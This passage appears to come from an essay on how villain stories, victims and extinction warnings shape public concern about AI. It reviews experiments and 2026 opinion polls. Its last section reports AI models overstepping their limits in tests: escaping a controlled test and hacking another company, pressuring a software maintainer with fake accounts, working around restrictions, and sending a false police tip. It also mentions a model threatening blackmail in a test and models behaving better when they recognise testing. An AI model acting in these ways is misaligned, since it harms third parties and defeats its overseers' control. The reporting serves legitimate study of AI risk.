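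Rosoff, John and Prager (2012), in *Flu, Risks, and Videotape*, showed 600 people in the Washington and Los Angeles areas simulated local news reports covering 15 days of a flu epidemic. Some learned that terrorists had released the virus, some that it had escaped from a medical laboratory, and some that its origin was unknown. As the epidemic grew, people who had learned of a terrorist release or a laboratory accident saw less risk than those who had learned that the origin was unknown, and were less inclined to avoid the flu. A culprit can therefore be less alarming than having no explanation. The results may differ because of the type of disaster. An attack on a theme park is soon over and the remaining danger is that the attackers will return, while a virus keeps spreading whoever released it.

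Intent also fails to explain how people value preventing deaths. Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities* describes a nationally representative American survey in which people valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as highly as preventing one from a natural disaster. That fits Gilbert's argument, but they valued preventing a traffic death about as highly as preventing a terrorism death, and most traffic deaths have no villain. Traffic was a greater danger to the respondents themselves, which may have raised the value they placed on preventing traffic deaths. Viscusi, an economist, also thinks some people believe disaster victims took a risk by living where they did, so part of the gap between terrorism and natural disasters may come from less sympathy for disaster victims rather than more fear of terrorists.

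### When climate change is sudden

Gilbert thought global warming wasn't happening fast enough to frighten people. Hurricanes partly test this idea, because they are sudden and local even if the warming that strengthens them is not. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in the south-eastern United States, five weeks before a presidential election. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026), the hurricane changed neither people's views on climate change nor whether they intended to vote for politicians who wanted stricter climate policies.

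A comparison across many countries gave a different result. AlphaGalileo's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* reports that people who had lived through extreme weather were more likely than others in the same country to see climate change as a serious danger. For heatwaves, the difference was about as large as that associated with a university education. But people who live in flood-prone or very hot places may differ from others in their country in other ways, so the study of Helene is better evidence of a single disaster's effect.

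A sudden disaster may not change minds about a slow danger if people don't connect the two. After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, liberals were 21 to 41 percentage points more likely than conservatives to link it to climate change. Similarly, a sudden failure at an AI-run bank might do little to make warnings about lost human influence more convincing if customers see only a software fault.

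### How neglected is climate change?

In surveys, most people say they are concerned about climate change. In 1989, 63 percent of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they worried a great deal or a fair amount about the greenhouse effect, and the share was about the same in the early 2020s. Peter Andre and colleagues reported in 2024 that, of nearly 130,000 people surveyed in 125 countries, 89 percent wanted their government to do more about global warming and 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight it. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about two-thirds of people in the typical country called climate change a major threat to their country, almost as many as said the same of terrorism.

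Polls about priorities support Gilbert's argument better than polls about concern do. In a Pew survey of Americans in early 2024, 63 percent said that defending the country against terrorism should be a top priority for the president and Congress, while 36 percent said so of climate change. Many people worry about climate change without considering it a top priority. If the same is true of AI, public neglect of its dangers could show up in polls about priorities but not in polls about concern.

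Governments can respond strongly even to a danger that is a low priority, as they did when the ozone layer was threatened. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Nobody had wanted to damage the ozone layer, and manufacturers had chosen the gases partly because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Governments still agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member of the United Nations eventually ratified.

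The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States supported the ozone treaty because it expected to prevent many skin cancers at home at a modest cost, but expected the Kyoto climate treaty to cost it more than it gained. That explanation has little to do with stories. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar instead emphasised how easily people could picture the ozone problem. He argued that popular culture had made the idea of a hole in a shield letting in harmful rays familiar, and that climate change had no comparable image. If Ungar is right, a structural threat can have a memorable story without a villain, and those who warn about a gradual loss of human influence to AI may need a similarly simple image.

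### Oil companies as the culprit

Campaigners have also tried to give climate change a villain. In 2015, InsideClimate News and the Los Angeles Times reported that the oil company Exxon had studied global warming for decades while publicly casting doubt on it, and campaigners adopted the slogan "Exxon Knew". Exxon's conduct makes it a plausible culprit for delaying action, though it was presumably trying to sell oil, not to warm the planet.

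The evidence that this strategy created public concern is weak. Americans were about as worried in 1989 as they were after the campaign. The strategy may have helped in other ways, for instance by encouraging lawsuits or keeping supporters active, but the polls can't show whether it did, or how worried Americans would have been without it.

Blaming a company could even make people less willing to help. *Linking Human Destruction of Nature to COVID-19 Increases Support for Wildlife Conservation* describes two opposing effects in earlier research. Outrage at a human cause can make people more willing to pay to repair the damage. But if they hold a third party responsible, such as a polluting firm, they may be willing to pay less than they would for a natural problem, because they don't feel responsible themselves. A campaign against oil companies might therefore increase support for suing them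 while making drivers less willing to pay a fuel tax. Blaming AI companies for job losses could similarly reduce support for publicly funded retraining.

### Whose values the remedy suits

The absence of a villain also can't explain why people disagree so much about climate change, since Democrats and Republicans are judging the same villainless danger. In Pew's 2024 survey, 59 percent of Democrats but only 12 percent of Republicans called climate change a top priority.

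The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues attribute such divisions to "cultural cognition", a tendency to accept or reject evidence about a risk according to the values of one's group. They argue that people who prize free enterprise doubt the danger of climate change because accepting it would justify restrictions on industry, and that people who already distrust industry find the danger easy to believe for the same reason. Kahan and his colleagues tested this explanation in a 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans. Those who knew more science and were better with numbers were on average slightly less worried about climate change, and the gap between cultural groups was widest among them. If people underrated the danger because they relied on instinct or didn't understand the science, the more knowledgeable participants should have been more worried.

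In *Solution Aversion*, published in 2014, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested more directly how a proposed remedy affects belief in a danger. They gave people the same scientific statement about rising temperatures with one of two policies attached, and neither version had a villain. When the policy was government regulation, 22 percent of Republicans agreed with the forecast, compared with 55 percent when the policy relied on the free market.

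Villains could still affect how concerned people are. If climate warnings all lack a clear culprit, that could lower everyone's concern, while group values still make some people more concerned than others. Groups may also choose villains that suit their values, so that one blames oil companies and another blames officials who want more power. Terrorism may have divided people less because fighting it seldom requires voters to change how they live.

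The two explanations predict different reactions to AI dangers. If having a villain matters most, people of all political loyalties would take rogue AI more seriously than a gradual loss of human influence. If the proposed remedy matters most, people who dislike regulation would doubt either danger more when the remedy is a government licence for AI developers than when it is a better technical safeguard sold by a private firm.

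## Experiments with AI stories: human-like wording, single victims and extinction warnings

Evidence from terrorism and climate change can only suggest how people will react to dangers from AI. Some researchers have given people texts about AI and measured how their views changed. Such experiments can test whether a story makes the threat in it more credible, and whether worry about one AI danger reduces worry about another. None of the main experiments compares the same AI disaster with and without a culprit, but they vary other common features of villain stories, such as a machine that seems to have a mind, a suffering person, or the end of humanity.

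### A machine that "thinks"

People often talk about AI as if it had a mind, saying, for example, that a chatbot knows or wants something. This makes it possible to cast AI as a villain. Critics worry that this language also makes AI systems seem more capable and independent than they are. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes what readers believe.

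They put together two packets of seven or eight pages from published explainers, news features and company posts. One was about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the other about the recommendation systems that suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon. They edited each packet into two versions with the same content. In the human-like version, the system acts, and the verbs suggest thought or intention. In the plain version, people use the system as a tool, or the verbs are more mechanical. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while another read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

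The participants were American residents without a background in computer science. They answered questions about AI before and after reading, and also took a short comprehension test on each article. After Hou and her colleagues removed those who did badly on the test, 815 people remained. Of these, 718 had read one of the four edited versions, and 97 had read a separate packet of warnings. For each question, the effect of the wording is the difference between two changes:

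effect = (after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version)

The questions gave 13 measures, covering who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good or bad for society. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 measures. The evidence was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

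A conventional significance test could not support that conclusion. It can reject the hypothesis that the wording has no effect, but when it fails to do so, the reason may be that the wording does nothing or that the study was too small. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is one

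A value of 5 means that the data are five times as probable if the wording has no effect as if it has one. A value of one-fifth means the reverse, and a value near 1 means that the data don't clearly favor either hypothesis. By a common convention, evidence counts as moderate from about 3.

How much a reader should change their mind also depends on what they believed beforehand. A Bayes factor of 4 in favor of no effect is moderate evidence, which should shift opinions but doesn't settle the matter. For someone who thought an effect was twice as likely as no effect, it changes the odds of no effect from 1:2 to 4:2, a probability of 67 percent. Someone who was undecided would end up at 80 percent.

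The calculation also requires a guess about how large any effect would be. If the guess is too large, a small real effect can look like no effect. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis for each technology, once with the expected effect size halved and once with it increased by half, and the results were mostly the same.

### What the warnings changed

The packet of warnings contained three texts that the researchers had shortened but not reworded. One was an overview of catastrophic AI risks, and another was a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak about the dangers. The third was a report by the AI company Anthropic on an artificial test in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

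People who read these texts became much more negative about AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times as probable if the readers' views had changed as if they had not, a ratio called the Bayes factor. Readers also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. Their views on whether AI will replace workers hardly changed, and neither did the responsibility they assigned to users and developers.

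The result on loss of control, the fear most closely tied to these texts, was inconclusive, possibly because of the study's design. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading. The first set included the mild claim that humans may rely too much on AI for important decisions, while the second included the claim that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in all five groups, probably because the second set was harder to accept. It fell by 0.14 points among people who had read the warnings and by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other groups. The warnings may therefore have increased fear of losing control relative to the other texts, but comparing one group's answers before and after the reading can't show this. The questions about safety testing also changed, which may explain part of that drop in confidence. The question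 about AI's overall effect on society stayed the same, so it provides the most reliable evidence that reading a text can change someone's view of AI.

So the content of a text seems to matter more than whether its verbs are human-like. An earlier experiment by Inie and colleagues, which Hou and colleagues cite, similarly found that human-like wording didn't affect people's trust in an AI system. This counts against the idea that a few carelessly chosen verbs make people fear machines. It is weaker evidence about AI villains, because the edited texts were neutral explainers in which nothing threatened anyone, such as a description of a recommendation system that "makes predictions" about films.

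The plain texts also tended to replace the machine with another agent. In the one about recommendation systems, companies use the systems to influence what people buy. Readers were therefore often comparing a machine that acts with a company that acts, whereas a structural account of AI risk would have no single culprit. Naming the companies didn't noticeably shift responsibility towards developers.

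The biggest limitation is that people read the texts only once. The average participant spent 38 minutes on the whole task but had been hearing about AI for years, and 89 percent had already used a chatbot. If human-like language had already shaped their views, a few more pages with or without it might not change them. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could build up with repetition, or matter across a large population even if it is tiny in each person. Researchers would have to follow readers for months to find out.

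Participants also described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, to test whether they would pick up human-like language from what they had read. They used more of it after reading the warnings. The paper calls this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor is about 2.7, and the paper calls a value of 2.9 weak in another comparison. If the effect is real, frightening texts may lead people to describe AI as more of an agent when they retell them.

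### One victim or many

A victim's suffering may move people whether or not anyone intended the harm. Tabi Ward and colleagues tested the effect of a victim in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. They wrote pairs of short stories about AI dangers, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One story in each pair followed an individual victim, while the other described the scale of the problem with statistics. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, reported their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

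Every story raised concern, but those about an individual raised it slightly more, by 0.06 points on the scale of concern (*p* = 0.016). Given the margin of error, the true difference could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice as large.

Readers also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and in a statistical analysis vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points. The remaining 0.02 could easily be due to chance. The results didn't support a rival explanation, that a story about one person makes a danger feel more controllable. But Ward and colleagues didn't vary vividness separately, and people may have called a story vivid because it worried them.

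The stories in each pair had different victims but were about the same danger, so comparing them can't show whether having a culprit makes a story more compelling. The most compelling story was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. Such an attack has a culprit, but a nerve agent is also deadlier than biased facial recognition and probably arouses more dread. This was also the only story about a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. Evidently a story can be compelling even if the danger it describes hasn't happened yet.

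Writers can also use a single victim's story to illustrate some structural threats. If biased software leads the police to arrest the wrong man, a journalist can tell his story without inventing a malicious programmer. Ward and colleagues point out that this is harder to do for human extinction, because it would affect billions of people and has not happened. A gradual loss of human influence is also hard to show through one person. A story about a woman whose benefits decision no official can explain would illustrate only an early step, not the eventual outcome.

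More concern also doesn't guarantee more action. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports a series of experiments on donations. Pictures and descriptions of a particular child affected people's emotions but not how much they were willing to give. In another experiment, people read either a letter from the parents of a child who had died of cancer or a description of a hospital's work. The letter had a stronger emotional effect, but the description led to higher donations.

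Stories can make a danger feel close even without a villain. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system to write scenarios about how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives. One study covered science funding and the other satellites, both of which people depend on without thinking about them much. The scenarios made both risks feel closer but changed attitudes less reliably. Existing opinions may be one reason. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the satellite issue over the previous two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in attitudes to it. A gradual loss of human influence is similarly easy to overlook in everyday life, so a personal scenario might help people imagine it too, at least until the issue becomes partisan.

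### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In June 2023, after several prominent warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, an editorial in the journal Nature told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This reflects the distraction hypothesis, which holds that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid scenarios in popular books make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it poses the greatest risk.

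*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, appeals to a principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. If that is right, some attention to extinction is justified even if it distracts people from other harms. Whether it distracts them is a separate, empirical question.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people and preregistered them, recording their predictions before collecting the data. One group saw five news headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, a second group saw five about its present harms, and a third saw five about its benefits. A control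 group saw no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits in up to three ways:

- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how probable the outcome is within ten years.
- Impact: how significant it would be if it happened.

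The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants and measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi realised that the capability question mixed likelihood with impact, so they measured the two separately in the second experiment, which had 1,500 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. The third, with 4,800 Americans, measured capability, likelihood and impact. The extinction headlines had the following main effects.

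| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
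| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p*-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three or four of the 69 unadjusted *p*-values would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

Extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The headlines do not seem to have distracted people from present harms, since ratings of those harms mostly rose slightly or stayed the same. In the first experiment, the headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing present harms, and this increase was about two-thirds as large as the one for catastrophe.

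The exception is the second experiment, in which people who saw extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. That result just missed the threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, but it should be taken seriously because the distraction hypothesis predicts it. It may also reflect how people use a scale. After reading about human extinction, someone might give a biased hiring system a 7 instead of an 8 without caring about it any less. The third and largest experiment did not repeat the drop. A rough estimate of its margins of error, based on its *p*-values, suggests that any fall in the ratings of present harms was unlikely to exceed about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales.

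Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd if some of the catastrophes would kill everyone. The upper end of a ten-point scale probably leaves too little room to distinguish a very serious problem from human extinction.

For individuals, these experiments are evidence against a finite pool of worry, the idea Agar and Vilaça used to argue that worry about Skynet displaces duller concerns. They better support the title of a forum post that cites them, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. In economics, two goods are complements if demand for one raises demand for the other, and a story about extinction might likewise make a reader more alert to AI's other problems.

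There is some evidence that stories can lead people to consider a wider range of harms. For *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), researchers asked people to name possible harms and sorted the answers into 17 types. In a group without stories, three types made up 79 percent of the answers: poorer health, loss of services and loss of privacy. People who had read stories named a greater variety of harms, and those who had also discussed them named the most varied. Entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types, was 2.3 without stories, 2.9 with stories and 3.7 with stories and discussion. These scores are equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types of harm. Political and cultural harms came up only in the discussion group. But these stories were about healthcare, and a story about human extinction might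 not lead people to consider the same range of problems.

### Where attention is limited

Survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, but newspapers and parliamentary committees must choose which dangers to focus on because front-page space and hearing time are limited. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi measured what people think of each danger, which is closer to credibility than to priority. They also had participants rank the risks and invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI, but they based their conclusion about the distraction hypothesis on the ratings of each danger.

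Extinction stories could therefore displace other subjects in the news or in legislation without changing any reader's opinion of those subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. It concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave well-documented harms less visible. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself claimed only that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

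*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument that talk of extinction distracts institutions into the effects such talk supposedly has, such as more hype and investment in AI. For each effect, one has to show that it happened, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it drew attention away from present harms. Investment in AI did rise, for instance, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and the release could also have caused the increase in warnings. Even if the warnings did bring in investment, a richer industry might receive more scrutiny over discrimination and job losses.

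The events of late 2023 give mixed evidence on whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI came after months of such warnings and still dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers' rights. Around the same time, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. But the British government's summit at Bletchley Park that November focused mainly on catastrophic risks. Nobody knows what the order or the summit would have covered without the warnings.

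Present harms also aren't always structural. Discrimination by algorithms mostly is, but deepfake pornography and deliberate misinformation have culprits. A gradual loss of human influence is a structural threat whose worst outcome lies in the future. Stories about rogue machines could draw attention away from it even while people remain as worried as ever about biased software. Hoes and Gilardi compared near dangers with distant ones, so their results give some reassurance about near dangers but can't rule out that people neglect distant dangers that have no villain.

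### Jobs and children against extinction

Maximum difference scaling comes closer to competition for limited space because it forces people to choose. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach, Isabella Scala and two colleagues used this method in October 2025 to test 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. On average, a respondent saw each message about three times.

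Jobs scored highest. Children came next and had the most consistent results across the three messages. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Job loss was the most persuasive theme, ahead of weapons, even though it is a structural threat and weapons imply a villain who wants to use them. But job loss also feels closer than weapons, so the result shows only that nearness and personal relevance may outweigh whatever advantage a villain gives. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. When nobody seems to be at fault, people may blame themselves or just try to cope, which would make a structural threat politically weaker than the level of concern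 suggests.

Forced choices rank messages but give little information about how persuasive each one is. A respondent who finds all four messages moving must still call one the least compelling, so existential risk could come last and still persuade many people. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say on a theme. The average for mental health fell sharply because of a single message, in which a speaker described an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real.

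That message used storytelling, which generally did worse in this test than plain statements of a concrete risk. Ward and colleagues had found that a story about one person raises concern more than statistics do. The two results are compatible because a one-line anecdote is too short to do much to make readers care about anyone, and a story may worry them without giving them a reason to contact a politician.

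Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stricter rules for AI, and they ran the test to find out how to bring that about. They consider extinction a real danger. Their plan is to mobilise people over jobs and children, then turn that pressure into measures such as independent audits and mandatory safety tests, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They had this strategy in mind and wrote the messages used to test it, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test with different messages. It doesn't invalidate the result, which must have been unwelcome to many people who share their fears. They acknowledge that they tested few messages and have no direct experimental evidence for their psychological explanation, that people avoid thinking about death and find such an unfamiliar danger hard to relate to.

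*From Catastrophic to Concrete* also reports that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the warnings and summits of 2023, but rose in August 2025 after news reports about a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. This fits the idea that one real victim can draw more public attention than a warning about everybody. The paper acknowledges, though, that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political involvement.

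### Should communicators use what works?

Ward and colleagues advise anyone who wants to increase concern about AI to tell vivid stories, ideally with an identifiable victim. They don't take a position on whether more concern is good, and they add that vividness can go too far, as it may have with the television series *Chernobyl* and nuclear power. A single case can show what a harm is like, but not how often it occurs. More concern is an improvement only if people worried too little before.

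People who explain science for a living have mixed feelings about such methods. Little and Dunstone (2025) interviewed 19 of them, including journalists, film-makers and stage-show presenters, for *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’*. The researchers described four kinds of content that people remember well (social, surprising, negative and survival-related information) and asked about the benefits and risks of using each.

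Many interviewees already used some of these. They liked to put people into their stories and were happy to use surprise when a finding really was surprising. Negative content was the most controversial, and all 19 had reservations about it. Some feared that audiences would feel helpless and give up, or stop listening after too much bad news. Others thought a frightening story might look manufactured, so people would trust it less even if it was accurate. Several were uncomfortable about using somebody's real grief to hold an audience's attention. More than one said a memorable story isn't enough if remembering it doesn't help people do anything.

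Little and Dunstone share the concern about accuracy but question some of the other worries. Young climate activists, for instance, have described anxiety and anger as part of what led them to act. Little and Dunstone also warn that restraint may put honest communicators "on the back foot", since people who spread conspiracy theories or sell advertising use the same devices without hesitation. But restraint could also make honest communicators more believable, provided audiences can recognise the devices.

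The problem of accuracy depends on which AI danger a communicator wants to describe. A faulty benefits system has real victims, who can agree or refuse to have their stories told, but a vivid account of a catastrophe that hasn't happened must be invented, like the story about the nerve agent. Inventing one is defensible if readers know it is a scenario and can find out how likely experts think it is. The strategy in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* raises a question of candour, because a parent who signs a petition about chatbots and children may not realise that the organisers also hope to prevent human extinction. The parent has less reason to complain if the measure would protect children anyway, as safety tests and audits might.

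Adding a victim to a true story is also safer than adding a villain. A real case, such as the unexplained benefits claim, makes the danger easier to picture without changing its causes. If the writer also invents a secret plan by the software company to take over the ministry, more readers may remember the report, but they will have learned about a different danger.

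## Incidents and opinion polls of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the public heard about real AI systems that had acted against instructions. Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI before and after these reports, so the polls offer a natural test of whether stories with a villain make people more afraid. Unlike in an experiment, where participants usually read about AI once in a text that a researcher chose, nobody controlled what else was in the news.

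In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had live internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. It tried to compromise a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

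On 9 October Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

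According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), OpenAI said its agents had escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems, and neither company knew at first. OpenAI also explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access.

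The autumn polls discussed here can't reflect Anthropic's disclosures of 9 October, because the last of them came out the day before. By mid-September the news included OpenAI's escaped agents, as well as warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who wanted AI development to slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. If fear rose that month, the cause could have been the escaped agents or the warnings.

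### Rogue agents or lax procedures

As with the Uber crash, a journalist can tell the story of each incident in two ways without changing the facts. In one version, a machine breaks out, deceives people and attacks strangers. In the other, engineers run a risky test with live internet access and are slow to notice that it has gone wrong.

Several news outlets blamed the AI itself in their headlines. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, wrote of "OpenAI's rogue agents", the Business Times referred to "AI misbehaviour", and Fortune reported that Claude had submitted the false tip. Anthropic and the institute gave their own reports drier titles, with phrases such as "unintended model actions" and "alignment failures". But Anthropic also called its model's conduct in the British test "a severe form of dishonesty", which sounds like a judgement of character. The Philadelphia police complained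 about procedure, calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

A few headlines can't show how the press as a whole covered the incidents. That would require taking a large sample of articles and recording whether each one attributes the harmful act to the system, its makers, or nobody in particular.

Some evidence also supports the version with a villain. The institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This makes it less likely that the model had mistaken a real target for part of an exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know whether they would behave as well in ordinary use.

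Journalists also made the poll results more dramatic. In mid-September the London firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults, on behalf of Politico, about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent called this "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, for a total of 63 percent. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described all of these respondents as afraid, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) went further by calling the majority "terrified".

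A person can see a moderate risk without being terrified or even worried. The headlines exaggerated the emotion, turning a result about credibility into one about concern or panic, but they left the machine's role in the story unchanged. The outlets were all retelling one poll, so the changes didn't accumulate as they would in a chain, but they went in the same direction as in the laboratory chains about nuclear energy.

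### Before and after the summer

Some opinions hardly changed. In March 2026, 55 percent of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said AI would "do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives, while 34 percent said it would do more good than harm. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, the figures were 53 and 34 percent.

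Americans also thought AI was moving too fast well before the incidents. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63 percent in a February survey. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent on a similar question in May, and a few weeks later found majorities among Democrats, Republicans and independents. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported 64 percent in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, almost the same as in February. There is no sign of a surge, though the Pew and AP-NORC figures aren't strictly comparable, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents answered "not sure" and nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed.

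Reuters reported that the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since the question was first used in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August sample was about as large, the margin of error for the change is nearly 4 points, so the "new high" could be due to chance.

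Fear of extinction has risen over a longer period, but not among everyone. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. YouGov had also found an increase during 2025, so at least part of the rise came before the incidents.

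Liberals and conservatives presumably heard much the same stories about rogue agents, and new evidence was available to both. If a memorable villain or new evidence were enough to raise concern, it should have risen somewhat among conservatives too. Politics is a likelier explanation for the gap. President Trump had played down the danger, and people who dislike regulation may resist a warning that seems to call for it. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. However, many conservatives also took extinction seriously. In the Politico poll, 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters.

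Worry about jobs, the most familiar structural threat, increased too. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey from June, 71 percent expected fewer jobs, compared with 64 percent in 2024. These increases are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a finite pool of worry, in which fear of rogue machines displaces fear of unemployment. One YouGov result does fit that idea, since the share of people who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell during 2025 as concern about extinction rose. But people can become less worried about their own industry for many reasons, such as having kept their jobs that year.

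### Two villains to choose from

Quinnipiac's September poll contains the two results that bear most directly on fear of rogue AI. When asked about the possibility of future AI systems threatening human survival, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, or 73 percent in all. When asked which of two dangers concerned them more, 52 percent chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33 percent chose "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity." Another 12 percent gave no opinion, and 2 percent volunteered that neither would happen.

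Even after weeks of news about rogue agents, more people feared human villains than mechanical ones. That counts against the idea that Skynet dominates the public's imagination. The result doesn't test the broader claim that people fear villains more than dangers without one, because both options had a villain. Respondents who worried most about unemployment, or about institutions slowly handing their decisions to software, had no matching option.

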